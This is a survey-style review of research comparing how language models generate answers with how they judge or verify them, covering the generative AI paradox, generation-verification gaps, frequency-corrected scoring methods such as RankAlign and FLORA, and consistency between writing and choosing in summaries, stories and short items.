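"The Generative AI Paradox" tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 language datasets covering dialogue, reading comprehension, summaries, common sense and inference. In one version of each task, the model wrote a response and crowdworkers judged whether it was correct. In the other, the model picked the correct response from a list. On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one model did better than people at writing responses but worse at picking them, and on 7 both models did.

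A validator's accuracy depends partly on the candidates it is given. GPT-4 always picked the correct summary of a news article when the other summaries were about unrelated topics. When the wrong summaries contained subtle errors, its accuracy fell to 19%, while people's stayed high.

West and colleagues also had the models answer multiple-choice questions about text they had just written. The models made frequent errors, and crowdworkers did better on the same questions. In one example, GPT-4 wrote a story in which three friends spent years sketching designs for a house, then answered that the friends had sketched only one. The comparison with human authors is weaker here, because West and colleagues assumed, without testing it, that people would do well on questions about their own writing.

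### Using verdicts to select answers

Other researchers asked whether a model's verdicts could improve its own output. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained OpenAI models to do three jobs: answer a question about a text, say whether an answer has flaws, and write a critique that points out a flaw. They wanted to compare these abilities on one scale, so they drew two answers from the model and tried three ways of picking between them:

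- at random, which measures the generator
- by the model's own verdict on whether each answer was flawed, which measures what they call the discriminator
- by how severe a flaw the model's critique identified, according to a human who checked it

They then measured how often the selected answer beat an ordinary one, counting ties as half a win. Random picking scores 50%. A perfect judge scores at most 75%, because half the time the ordinary answer is the one it picked, and they tie.

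Selecting answers by verdict and selecting them by critique both beat random selection, except where a model could not do the task at all. On summaries, selecting by verdict gave better answers than selecting by critique, and the advantage did not shrink in larger models. Saunders and colleagues take this as a sign that models can detect flaws that they do not put into words. They also mention a less interesting possibility, that the model recognises the style of particular human writers and has learned whose answers tend to be flawed. On addition and a reading-comprehension test, critiques did better than verdicts, so neither is consistently more informative.

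The generation-verification gap that Song and colleagues defined also measures what selection gains, whether a model judges its own answers or another model's. Let J(f) be the average quality of the answers that model f writes. Let f[w(û_g)] be the same answers after reweighting by the verdicts of model g, for example by dropping every answer that g scores below 8 out of 10. Then

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

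A model that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one percentage point, so Song and colleagues also use a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the room for improvement.

"Mind the Gap" sampled 128 answers to each question, had a model judge each answer once, and measured the gap as the accuracy gained by keeping only the answers judged best. On grade-school maths problems, small models such as Llama 2 7B gained nothing with nearly any way of asking for the verdict. When models reasoned before scoring each answer from 1 to 10, the gap relative to the generator's error rate grew steadily with pretraining compute. When one model judged another's answers, a stronger judge widened the gap and a stronger generator narrowed it, because a stronger generator's errors are harder to spot.

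Two other tasks gave less expected results. On trivia questions, the gap was below one point for every Qwen2 model, including the largest, which answered 41% correctly. Filtering raised the largest Qwen2 model's accuracy on 4-by-4 sudoku from 9% to 26% but didn't help the smaller ones. A completed sudoku is much easier to check than to produce, so one would expect every model to benefit. Song and colleagues suggest that checking still takes some reasoning, and that smaller models' training data contains plenty of checked maths but little checked sudoku.

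A model's verdict also depended on how it was asked to judge. The probability of the word "Correct" and the score from 1 to 10 correlated only weakly across answers. For Qwen2 72B, keeping only the answers that passed every check gave a gap of 3.65 points, compared with 2.51 for the best single check.

### How both results can hold

West and colleagues compare a model with people, while Song and colleagues compare a model's answers before and after it filters them. A model can judge worse than people and still improve its answers by filtering them. Suppose people write acceptable answers 80% of the time and judge correctly 95% of the time, while a model writes acceptable answers 90% of the time and judges correctly 85% of the time, whether or not the answer is acceptable. The model writes better than people but judges worse, as the paradox predicts. If it discards the answers it judges unacceptable,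 the acceptable share still rises from 90% to 98%.

In West and colleagues' experiments with images, the models that generated pictures were also less accurate than the separate models that picked out the right one. West and colleagues still count this as support for the paradox, because the models that picked pictures did worse than people, and most people could not paint the pictures at all.

The candidates being judged also differ. Song and colleagues' validators saw a model's ordinary answers, many of them plainly wrong, whereas the summaries on which GPT-4 scored 19% contained errors chosen to be hard to notice. A model may be good enough to filter its own output and still fail to judge answers that are only slightly wrong.

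### Where judging is the more accurate mode

Davidson and colleagues provide the most direct recent evidence on facts. They taught open models invented facts, and the models learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it. At some points recognition was well above chance while recall was near zero. Further training on unrelated facts then damaged recall faster than recognition. A model that has only partly learned a fact, or partly forgotten it, may therefore judge answers correctly but fail to produce the right answer itself.

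They also tested GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models on stock index prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. Each model had to give the correct figure, accept the true figure and reject a false one. GPT 5.4 gave the right figure 45% of the time and judged correctly 73% of the time, but these rates aren't directly comparable because guessing alone gets half of the verdicts right. If a model can recall a share g of the facts, recognises only those and guesses on the rest, it should judge correctly in g + (1 − g)/2 of cases. The last column of the table gives this expected rate.

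| Model | Gave the right figure | Judged correctly | Expected from recall plus guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 73% | 72.5% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30% | 63% | 65% |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0% | 39% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 83% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 82% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 67% | 68% |

The figures match to within two points for every model except the smallest GPT model, which did worse than guessing. On average, these results do not show that the models draw on more knowledge when they judge than when they answer.

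In some cases, though not on average, models check answers more accurately than recall and guessing would allow. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time, accepted true scores 80% of the time and rejected false ones 88% of the time. Its verdicts were right 84% of the time overall, compared with the 75% that recall and guessing would produce. If GPT 5.4 judged a true and a false score for the same game, and its two verdicts were independent, it would accept only the true one 70% of the time and only the false one 2% of the time. Part of this advantage may come from the test, because the false scores were off by one to ten points. A rough memory of the game would be enough to reject many of them, but answering requires the exact score.

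Verdicts also lean towards "yes". GPT 5.4 accepted 82% of true figures but rejected only 64% of false ones. With more reasoning it accepted 90% and rejected 61%, and its recall did not change. In questions about pop charts, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 were more likely to accept a wrong song if that song had held the same position in a neighbouring week.

Davidson and colleagues suggest that Song and colleagues found no gap on trivia because the models had seen those facts often enough to recall them as well as they recognized them. This explanation is doubtful because one model answered only 41% of the questions. A likelier reason is that Song and colleagues had models judge their own wrong answers, which were presumably plausible to the model that wrote them, whereas Davidson and colleagues supplied the false figures themselves.

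Training a language model to solve math problems can improve its solving without improving its judgment of solutions. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small Qwen2.5 models either to solve problems or to judge their own solutions, using the true answers as the standard for both. Training to solve changed their accuracy at judging another model's solutions by +0.4, −4.6 and +4.4 points, while training to judge raised it by 16.7, 5.9 and 5.0 points. Training to judge also made the models about as good at solving as training to solve did, with average scores of 21.7%, 29.5% and 38.4%, compared with 20.2%, 28.5% and 38.9%. In these models, skill at judging seems to carry over to solving more reliably than the reverse.

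The comparison is less certain on harder problems. *UQ* (2025) reports that models are more accurate at validating answers than at giving them, and that the gap widens as models get more capable. The trend is noisy, and the better answerer is not always the better judge. OpenAI's o3, for example, was a stronger validator than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The loophole also returns in a new form on the project's unsolved questions, where most models gave only wrong answers. The validator rejected all of them and agreed with human reviewers 100% of the time, but a validator that always said "wrong" would have done the same.

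When models verify mathematical proofs, unstable verdicts are a separate problem from low accuracy. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that smaller open models trailed frontier models by only about 10% in accuracy but were up to 25% less consistent in their verdicts. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) also treats a single verdict as too unstable to trust, and proposes a grader that weighs several possible grades, each with its own analysis of the errors.

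Judging therefore has the clearest advantage over generating on facts that a model has half learned and on problems where a capable model can check the steps. It has little or no advantage on facts the model knows well, and it can be much worse when the wrong options are close to the right one.

### Tasks without a right answer

All these comparisons need a standard outside the model. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) makes this explicit by assuming that every response is either valid or invalid. It defines a consistent model as one that approves exactly the responses it believes valid and writes only those. There is no such set of valid responses for a poem or a summary.

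Li and colleagues could check the sums in their experiments, but they used GPT-4's ratings to score rewrites in a given style. A rewrite counted as "accurate" if GPT-4 rated it highly, so the score compares one model's judgment of style with another's. Human raters would provide a different standard, but they also disagree with one another. GPT-4 picked its own rewrite over the original as the better match for the style 94.3% of the time, so its writing and its judging usually agreed about what humour or formality looks like. If it had picked the original, the experiment could not have shown whether the rewrite or the judgment was wrong.

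## How an answer's probability relates to the verdict on it

Some correct answers are rarely given, such as "mammal" for a poodle. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* gives a medical example. A model should accept both "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" as names for a sudden blockage of blood flow to the heart, but when asked for the name, it will usually write "heart attack", as most people would.

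The difference grows when a question has many answers. There are seven noble gases, including helium and oganesson, a synthetic element that few people have heard of. A good validator accepts all seven, but the generator has to divide its probability among them, and in practice helium gets far more than oganesson. Some researchers think the ideal split is equal, and others think it should match how often people mention each answer. Anyone who measures disagreement between generator and validator therefore has to define agreement first.

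### Competition between valid answers

This problem first caused trouble in multiple-choice tests, where researchers used to score models such as GPT-3 by comparing the probabilities of the listed options. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Surface Form Competition* that these options also compete with answers that are not on the list. In one question, about what a person should use to submerge himself in water, the only sensible option is "whirlpool bath". A model may give most of its probability to "bathtub", an unlisted answer with much the same meaning, and very little to "whirlpool bath". Spelling alone could also reverse GPT-3's ranking. When asked for the most populous nation in North America, it ranked "USA" above "Canada", but "Canada" above "U.S. of A."

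Holtzman and colleagues corrected for this by dividing out how likely the answer is anyway:

score = P(answer | question) / P(answer | neutral lead-in)

The neutral lead-in is a short phrase such as "the answer is:". With the largest GPT-3 model, the correction raised accuracy from 33% to 58% on one set of science questions but lowered it from 74% to 63% on another.

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) showed in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* that competition between synonyms can't change a model's choice if the probability left over for text outside the answer options is smaller than the gap between the top two options. Suppose a model gives "whirlpool bath" 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, which leaves 0.10 for everything else it might write. Even if all of that went to synonyms of "puddle", the total for "puddle" would be only 0.45, and the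 model would still choose "whirlpool bath". When instruction-tuned models saw the list of options and two worked examples, competition could have affected at most 5% of their choices.

In models that benefited from seeing the options, the correction generally reduced accuracy. It also introduces a bias against answers that fit many questions. Competition between wordings therefore matters little when a model picks from a visible list, but it remains a serious problem when the model writes freely.

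Probability is also an imperfect guide to grammaticality. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) treats a sentence's probability as depending on both how likely anyone is to express its message and whether the sentence is grammatical. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge" because people seldom write about several moons.

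Hu and colleagues measured how well probability separates grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. They used the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. Across unrelated sentences, none of their probability-based scores had an AUROC above 75%. When they compared pairs of sentences that differed only slightly, the models gave the grammatical one a higher probability about 80% of the time.

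### Correlating answers with verdicts

RankAlign, the 2025 method of Rodriguez and colleagues, does not correct for frequency. Its test of agreement is stricter than checking whether a model approves the answers it wrote, because it covers many candidate answers, including ones the model would rarely write. Rodriguez and colleagues computed the generator's and validator's log-odds for each candidate, then measured the correlation between the two across candidates. A correlation of 1 means that plotting one against the other gives a rising straight line.

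They also trained models to agree more closely. Their method takes two question-answer pairs, such as "olives: fruit" and "poodle: mammal", where the model is much more likely to write one answer than the other. It then trains the model to say "Yes" more readily to the answer it is more likely to write. The penalty has the same form as the one for reward models:

−log σ(log P(Yes | likelier answer) − log P(Yes | less likely answer))

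The table shows the effect on Gemma-2-2B. The last two columns give the average reciprocal rank of the right answer. The reciprocal rank is 1 if the model ranks the right answer first, 1/2 if second, and so on.

| Task | Correlation before | Correlation after | Reciprocal rank before | Reciprocal rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a category (poodle: mammal) | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
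| Finding a synonym in context | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.18 | almost 0 |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| Answering trivia questions | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.10 |

The correlation rose by 0.32 on average, but the model became much worse at producing right answers in three of the four tasks. Verdicts can also get worse. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, the correlation on trivia rose from 0.19 to 0.65, while the share of right answers the model approved fell from 64% to zero. The penalty depends only on the difference between two verdicts, so all of them can shift towards "No" while their order improves.

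The trivia and last-word tests also contained only right answers. An ideal validator would approve all of them with near certainty, so its verdicts would have no meaningful differences to correlate with the generator's probabilities. A high correlation on such a test suggests that the verdicts are influenced by how likely the generator is to use a particular wording, for example by favoring "heart attack" over "myocardial infarction" when both are correct.

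Training the generator to follow the validator usually raised the correlation less than training the validator to follow the generator. Training on category names also improved Gemma's agreement on synonyms and trivia, but training on trivia lowered its agreement on categories by 0.20.

Training can make a model approve more of its own top answers without strengthening the correlation between an answer's probability and the verdict on it. Rodriguez and colleagues tried the earlier method of training only on examples where generator and validator agree. On synonyms, this raised the share of Gemma's own top answers that it approved from 42% to 93%, while the correlation fell slightly, from 0.58 to 0.55.

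### What one belief would imply

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train models directly for consistency, including consistency between what a model does and how it evaluates it. They would combine this with ordinary training on true answers, because a model can be consistent in trivial ways. RankAlign's results suggest another risk, that training can enforce the wrong relation between answers and verdicts.

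*Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* derives a relation that accounts for frequency. It starts from an imaginary agent that answers a single question. The agent considers lists, each of which marks every possible answer as valid (1) or invalid (0). For the noble gases, the true list marks every name of the seven elements with a 1. The agent doesn't know which list is true, so it gives each list v a probability p(v).

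The validator's probability that an answer y is correct is the total probability of the lists that mark it valid:

p_V(y) = Σ p(v), summed over lists that mark y valid

To write an answer, the agent draws a list according to these probabilities and picks an answer from it. Let π(y | v) be the chance that it picks y from list v. This captures habits of speech, such as mentioning helium more readily than oganesson. The *support constraint* says that π(y | v) is zero whenever list v marks y invalid, so the agent never gives an answer that it takes to be wrong. Lists that mark y invalid then contribute nothing to the probability of writing it:

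p_G(y) = Σ p(v) π(y | v), summed over lists that mark y valid

Dividing p_G(y) by p_V(y) gives the average chance of picking y from a list that marks it valid. If we call this average a(y), then

p_G(y) = p_V(y) × a(y)

The probability of writing an answer, p_G, is therefore the probability that the answer is valid, multiplied by how readily the agent says it when it is valid. We can't separate these factors from p_G alone, since p_G may be low because the agent doubts the answer or because it seldom gives that answer even when it is valid.

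The solution is to ask the agent for a *wrong* answer as well. It again draws a list, but now picks only from the answers marked invalid. If b(y) is the average chance of picking y from a list that marks it invalid, the same reasoning gives

p_G′(y) = (1 − p_V(y)) × b(y)

Dividing the equation for p_G by the one for p_G′ and rearranging gives the theorem:

p_V(y) / (1 − p_V(y)) = (p_G(y) / p_G′(y)) × r(y), where r(y) = b(y) / a(y)

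The left side is the validator's odds. In logarithms, the validator's log-odds equal log p_G − log p_G′ + log r. The *frequency-corrected score* leaves out the last term:

corrected score = log p_G(y) − log p_G′(y)

If an answer is rare only because its name is rare, the agent will seldom give it as either a right or a wrong answer, so the subtraction cancels the effect of the name's rarity.

An example with invented numbers shows the difference this makes. Suppose we ask a model for a noble gas, and then for something that is not a noble gas.

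| Answer | Probability when asked for a right answer | Probability when asked for a wrong answer | Raw score (log p_G) | Corrected score | Chance of being valid if r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helium | 0.6 | 0.01 | −0.5 | 4.1 | 98% |
| Nitrogen | 0.01 | 0.3 | −4.6 | −3.4 | 3% |
| Oganesson | 0.001 | 0.0001 | −6.9 | 2.3 | 91% |

The raw scores put nitrogen, which is not a noble gas, above oganesson, which is. The corrected scores put nitrogen last.

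### The assumptions behind the correction

The theorem is simple algebra, but applying it to a language model requires several assumptions. Every answer must be either valid or invalid, never partly correct. The validator must never be completely certain, or the formula would divide by zero. The model must satisfy the support constraint, although real models may repeat popular misconceptions that they reject when asked. The prompts must measure what they are supposed to, which a prompt for wrong answers may not do because developers rarely train models to give them on request.

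The assumption that r is near 1 is doubtful if taken literally. There are seven noble gases and far more things that aren't, so each wrong answer should get a small share of the probability, making b much smaller than a. But ranking the answers to a single question requires only that r be similar for all of them, because a shared factor shifts every score by the same amount.

Even this weaker condition can fail. A model asked for a wrong answer may favour a plausible one such as nitrogen, which makes r larger for nitrogen than for oganesson. In the invented example, r would have to be more than 300 times larger to reverse their order, but a factor of only just over six would reverse the order of helium and oganesson. Nobody can check these ratios directly, because r depends on averages over lists that exist only in the theory.

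The most important assumption is that a single coherent belief, p(v), underlies the right answers, the wrong answers and the verdicts. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* acknowledges that language models have no such belief but treats the relation as a useful target.

There is some evidence that verdicts and probabilities are only loosely connected. Song (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models on grammar and word prediction. If a model used its own probabilities when it judged, its verdicts should predict those probabilities better than they predict a nearly identical model's. The study found no evidence that they do. Verdicts and probabilities could still reflect the same belief, since two nearly identical models may hold nearly the same one.

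### Training on the corrected score

FLORA (Frequency-corrected Learning of Ordered Rank Alignment) is the training method built on this theorem. It uses the same kind of penalty as RankAlign, but it trains the generator to follow the validator, compares only answers to the same question, and replaces raw scores with corrected ones. It also trains on labelled examples of right answers and right verdicts. A version of the correction that needs less compute subtracts the log-probability of the answer with no prompt, which is close to what Holtzman and colleagues did.

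The experiments covered three tasks: following detailed instructions (for example, writing an email with at least ten placeholders in square brackets), completing Python functions, and naming members of a category. They used two Gemma models, with 9 and 31 billion parameters, and Qwen-3.5-9B from Alibaba. *Generator AUROC* is the chance that a right answer gets a higher generator score than a wrong answer to the same question.

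The correction helped even before any training. The table gives results for Gemma-2-9B on instructions and categories and for Gemma-4-31B on programs.

| Task | Measure | Raw score | Corrected with the wrong-answer prompt | Corrected with the unprompted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Generator AUROC | 57.5% | 64.5% | 81.0% |
| Instructions | Correlation with verdicts | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
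| Programs | Generator AUROC | 65.7% | 71.1% | 72.9% |
| Programs | Correlation with verdicts | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Categories | Generator AUROC | 66.9% | 81.2% | 77.7% |
| Categories | Correlation with verdicts | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

Training with FLORA improved agreement further. The correlation was up to 0.27 higher than with the next-best method (0.63 against 0.36 for Gemma-2-9B on instructions, and 0.76 against 0.49 for Gemma-4-31B on programs), though RankAlign had slightly higher correlations on categories. FLORA's generator AUROC was the highest in four of the six combinations of task and model, by up to 7.3 points (94.2% against 86.9% for Gemma-4-31B on programs), and tied with RankAlign's in a fifth. In the sixth, Qwen on programs, ordinary training on labelled examples did better (94.1% against 88.9%).

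The frequency correction accounts for only part of these gains. When the researchers left it out of training but still applied it in testing, the correlation fell only from 0.63 to 0.61 on instructions and from 0.74 to 0.73 on categories. Much of the improvement on instructions must therefore come from other parts of the method, such as the labels or the pairing of answers to the same question. The correction mattered more on programs, where the correlation fell from 0.76 to 0.60.

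The results on programs may also be flawed. To create answers that were correct but unusual, the researchers changed the variable names in all the correct programs to capital letters. A model trained on labelled examples could learn to favour capital letters instead of working code. This might explain why the accuracy of Gemma-4-31B's verdicts on programs rose from 71% to as much as 88%. On categories, where no such clue was available, accuracy fell by up to 2.5 points.

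### How much of the gap is legitimate

The untrained models give a rough estimate of how much frequency matters. On categories, the validator had an AUROC of 94.9%, 28 points above the raw generator score. Subtracting the unprompted probability closed 11 points, or 39%, of that gap. On programs it closed 29% of a 25-point gap. On instructions it closed nearly all of the gap, since the corrected generator score separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as the validator, whose AUROC was 78.4%. The wrong-answer prompt is less suitable for this estimate because it removes frequency but also adds a second judgment to the score, the model's view of what is wrong.

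On instructions, the corrected generator and the validator were about equally accurate, but their correlation was only 0.44, so they often ranked particular answers differently. Even the best correction on each task left correlations between 0.39 and 0.50, which means that a straight line would account for only about 15% to 25% of the variation in verdicts. The rest comes partly from inconsistency and partly from error in the correction, including differences in r, so these figures don't show exactly how inconsistent the models are.

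Unusual style is another legitimate reason for a generator and a validator to differ. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, tested 17 models on 282 pairs of sentences that differed only in which word was emphasised. For example, a speaker asked who Phil gave a book to would say "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR", not "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator". Earlier work found that small models do worse when asked about language than when researchers compare their probabilities directly, and *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) warned against treating the two methods as interchangeable.

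Pasternak found the same weakness in small models, but the larger Gemma 4 models were much more accurate when they chose directly between the two sentences than when they were scored by the probabilities they gave them. Pasternak's explanation is that models rarely emphasise words without being asked, so the probabilities of such sentences are a poor guide to what the models know. To test this, Pasternak replaced the capitals with random symbols, as in "$:#book#:$". Accuracy based on probabilities then fell proportionally more than accuracy in direct choices, as the explanation predicts.

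Questions with a single right answer are a cleaner test. If every list marks exactly one answer valid, the agent in the theorem must write that answer whenever it draws the list. Its probability of writing an answer, summed over the different wordings, should therefore equal its probability of approving it.

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) studied about 1,700 questions of this kind, such as who wrote a book or which company made a product. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question from three open models and compared ways of ranking them. One method used the probability that the model would write the answer, and another used the probability it gave to "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. The second method ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably for every model and type of question.

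One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. The table shows how Gemma-2-9B scored four of the answers.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | almost 0 | 0.980 |

Some of this is a difference in wording. The model never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, but "Volvo" is the more natural way to say it. Wording can't explain why the model wrote either form only about 1% of the time but approved both with a probability above 0.9. The verdicts also contradict one another, since the model gave both BMW and Volvo a probability above 0.9 and they can't both be the only maker. A validator that accepts answers this readily is a poor standard for correcting the generator,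 even though it ranks answers better on average.

Frequency and wording therefore explain about a third of the validator's advantage on categories and programs, and nearly all of it on instructions. They don't explain the low correlations that remain after correction, or the gap on questions with only one right answer, where at least some of the disagreement is a real inconsistency.

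## Writing compared with choosing when there is no right answer

Tasks such as summarising, writing stories and suggesting baby names have no right answer, but researchers can still check whether what a model writes has the same features as what it chooses. A model that writes long summaries but picks short ones is inconsistent, whichever length is better.

### GPT-4o's priorities in summaries

Oh and colleagues call their method for this comparison PROFILE. They had a model write summaries aimed at scores from 1 to 5 and, of any two, treated the one with the higher target score as the one the model preferred. To test judging, they showed the model two summaries from an existing dataset of human preferences and had it pick one or declare a tie.

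PROFILE then extends the length score described earlier to other features of the text:

factor score = (C − D) / (C + D + T)

C is the number of pairs in which the favoured summary has more of the feature, D is the number in which it has less, and T is the number of ties. A negative score means the favoured summary usually has less of the feature.

| Feature of the summary | People | GPT-4o judging | GPT-4o writing |
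|---|---|---|---|
| Same intent as the post | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.14 |
| Same formality as the post | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Number of facts | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.84 |
| Share of the post's facts covered | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.78 |
| Length | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| Coherence | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Share of words not in the post | −0.17 | −0.21 | 0.51 |

Three other features (fluency, invented facts and straying from the main point) scored close to zero in all three columns. The clearest conflict is in the last row. GPT-4o uses more new words when it writes summaries meant to score higher, but when it judges, it tends to pick the summary with fewer new words, as people do.

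Oh and colleagues summarise the comparison with Kendall's tau, which measures how similar two rankings are. Ten features make 45 pairs, and tau is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by 45. When judging, GPT-4o ordered 41 of the 45 pairs as people did, so tau is 0.822. When writing, it matched people on 26, so tau is 0.156, barely better than chance. The same scores show that GPT-4o's writing and judging put only 28 of the 45 pairs in the same order, a tau of 0.24.

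### What the target scores measure

The contrast between 0.822 and 0.156 is probably exaggerated, because PROFILE handles ties differently in the two modes. When two summaries have the same amount of a feature, PROFILE counts the pair towards the total in writing but drops it in judging. Ties are rare for length but probably common for intent, which GPT-4o labelled only as matching the post or not. If 80% of pairs tied on intent and the favoured summary was the better match in all the rest, intent would score 0.2 in writing and 1 in judging, even though the model favours it equally in both.

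Intent and formality, which has only three grades, account for 11 of the 19 pairs that GPT-4o's writing ranks differently from people. Moving both features to the top of the writing ranking would raise tau to 0.64. The results for length and new words are more reliable, because ties on length are rare and dropping ties can't change the sign of a score.

A summary written for a target score may also reflect what the model expects a grader to like instead of its own preference. The prompt asks for summaries "that would each get a score of 1,2,3,4 and 5" without saying who gives the scores. Similarly, a writer who prefers plain prose might write ornately for a teacher who rewards it. The prompt also asks for the lowest score first, so the model writes the summary aimed at a 5 last and has to improve on four weaker versions. Finally, the model writes to a scale but judges by comparing pairs,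 and this difference alone can change the order of preference.

Some evidence suggests that the targets capture how models ordinarily write, since GPT-4o's ordinary summaries most resembled the ones it aimed at a 5. But one Tulu 2.5 model's ordinary summaries were about as similar to those aimed at a 1 (0.83) as to those aimed at a 5 (0.86). When GPT-4o answered questions from a forum for academics, its ordinary answers had a similarity of only 0.69 to those aimed at a 5. A more direct test would be to name different graders in the prompt and see whether the model's priorities change.

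The two modes also involved different texts, since GPT-4o wrote one set of summaries and judged another. Oh and colleagues partly addressed this by showing people 90 pairs of GPT-4o's own summaries. In 72% of pairs, most annotators preferred the summary with the higher target. That summary was nearly always the longer one, so people mostly preferred GPT-4o's longer summaries too. On the dataset's summaries, their length score of 0.26 means they chose the longer one about 63% of the time.

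GPT-4o's target scores agreed with people on 72% of its own pairs, and its verdicts agreed with people on 78% of the dataset's pairs. This gap is much smaller than the one between the two taus. Llama 3.1 70B had the highest agreement on its own summaries, 76%, even though its tau for writing was only 0.111. A model can weigh features very differently from people and still usually favour the same summary, because a summary aimed at a 5 tends to be better than one aimed at a 1 in many ways.

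The advantage of judging also varies by model and task. All the models in the main comparison ranked features more like people when judging summaries than when writing them. On the forum questions, GPT-4o's tau was 0.56 for writing and 0.94 for judging, but the tau for Mixtral, an open model, was higher for writing (0.67) than for judging (0.56). On questions answered from documents, Mixtral's tau was 0.78 for writing and −0.20 for judging.

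GPT-4o's verdicts can still change what it writes. In another experiment, with 100 posts, GPT-4o wrote two summaries, picked the better one and gave a reason, then wrote an improved version. The features that increased in the new version matched people's priorities with a tau of 0.45. When GPT-4o revised without this feedback, tau was −0.07 if it saw both summaries and −0.29 if it saw only one. Its verdicts therefore contain information about what people want that it does not use when it is only asked to improve a summary.

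### Training changes stories more than verdicts on them

Researchers can avoid target scores by studying what a model writes when it simply answers a prompt. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) did this with stories in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, using two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. They followed each family from the base model, which only continues text, through training on example answers and then on ranked pairs of answers. Such training is known to make a model's writing more predictable. They wanted to know whether it also makes the model prefer predictable writing when it judges.

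They measured a story's predictability by its average surprise per token (negative log-probability) under the other family's base model. Stories from the trained OLMo-2 models were 7% to 9% less surprising than those from the OLMo-2 base model, and for Zephyr the drop was 24% to 25%. Each model also judged which story was better in 200 pairs written by the other family. Training did not raise any judge's estimated preference for the more predictable story by even one percentage point. Because there were only ten writing prompts, the data do not rule out a shift of up to about five points on the pairs that differed most.

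This suggests that training can change how a model writes while barely changing what it chooses, which would make its writing and choices disagree. However, the stories in each pair came from different stages of training, so a preference for predictable writing is hard to separate from a preference for stories by better-trained models. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to avoid this problem by building pairs from a single model, but many of the less predictable stories no longer made sense.

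The judges were much more sensitive to the question. Nik Khah and Bahreini also showed them intact stories next to the same words in random order. The Zephyr model trained on example answers picked the intact story 88% of the time when asked which was "better", but picked the scrambled one 87% of the time when asked which was "more creative". These are different standards, so some change is legitimate, but few readers would call scrambled words creative. The model may have taken "creative" to mean merely "unusual".

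Model judges are also worse at predicting human preferences in creative writing than GPT-4o was with summaries. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested whether 14 models preferred the same text in each pair as people did. OpenAI's o3 agreed with people 48.1% of the time, no better than guessing, and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed 57.5% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement ranged from 80.0% on English poetry to 34.8% on scripts.

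In other cases, a model's writing and judging agree with each other but not with people, and a consistency check would not detect the problem. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that human readers found stories by people and by models largely indistinguishable in quality. The model judge strongly favoured the models' stories, although nothing in the text revealed who had written them.

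### Choosing between numbers, names and cities

Long texts differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which difference decided a choice. Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, therefore used very short items: numbers below 1,000, common American first names and names of fictional cities. For each kind of item, they made 200 pairs, showed each pair in both orders, and asked for a preference in 50 different wordings, which gave 20,000 choices per model. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3.5 35B, but report no city results for Qwen.

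All five models shared some strong preferences. They chose the larger number in 70% to 79% of comparisons. They chose names that were more popular among babies born in 2020 in 65% to 75% of comparisons, but names that were more popular in 1960 in only 34% to 42%. People tend to match the made-up word "bouba" with round shapes and "kiki" with spiky ones. The models chose names with more of the softer "bouba" letters in 53% to 62% of comparisons, a weaker effect that was not statistically significant in every model. Order had a large effect on one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which chose whichever name came first 82% of the time.

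The cause of a leaning is harder to establish because features overlap. Multiples of ten won only 37% to 52% of ordinary comparisons. But when Blumer and colleagues compared numbers matched as closely as possible on other features, being a multiple of ten raised the chance of winning by 31 to 35 percentage points. A likely reason is that multiples of ten are also even and tend to have low digit sums, and numbers with those features usually lost.

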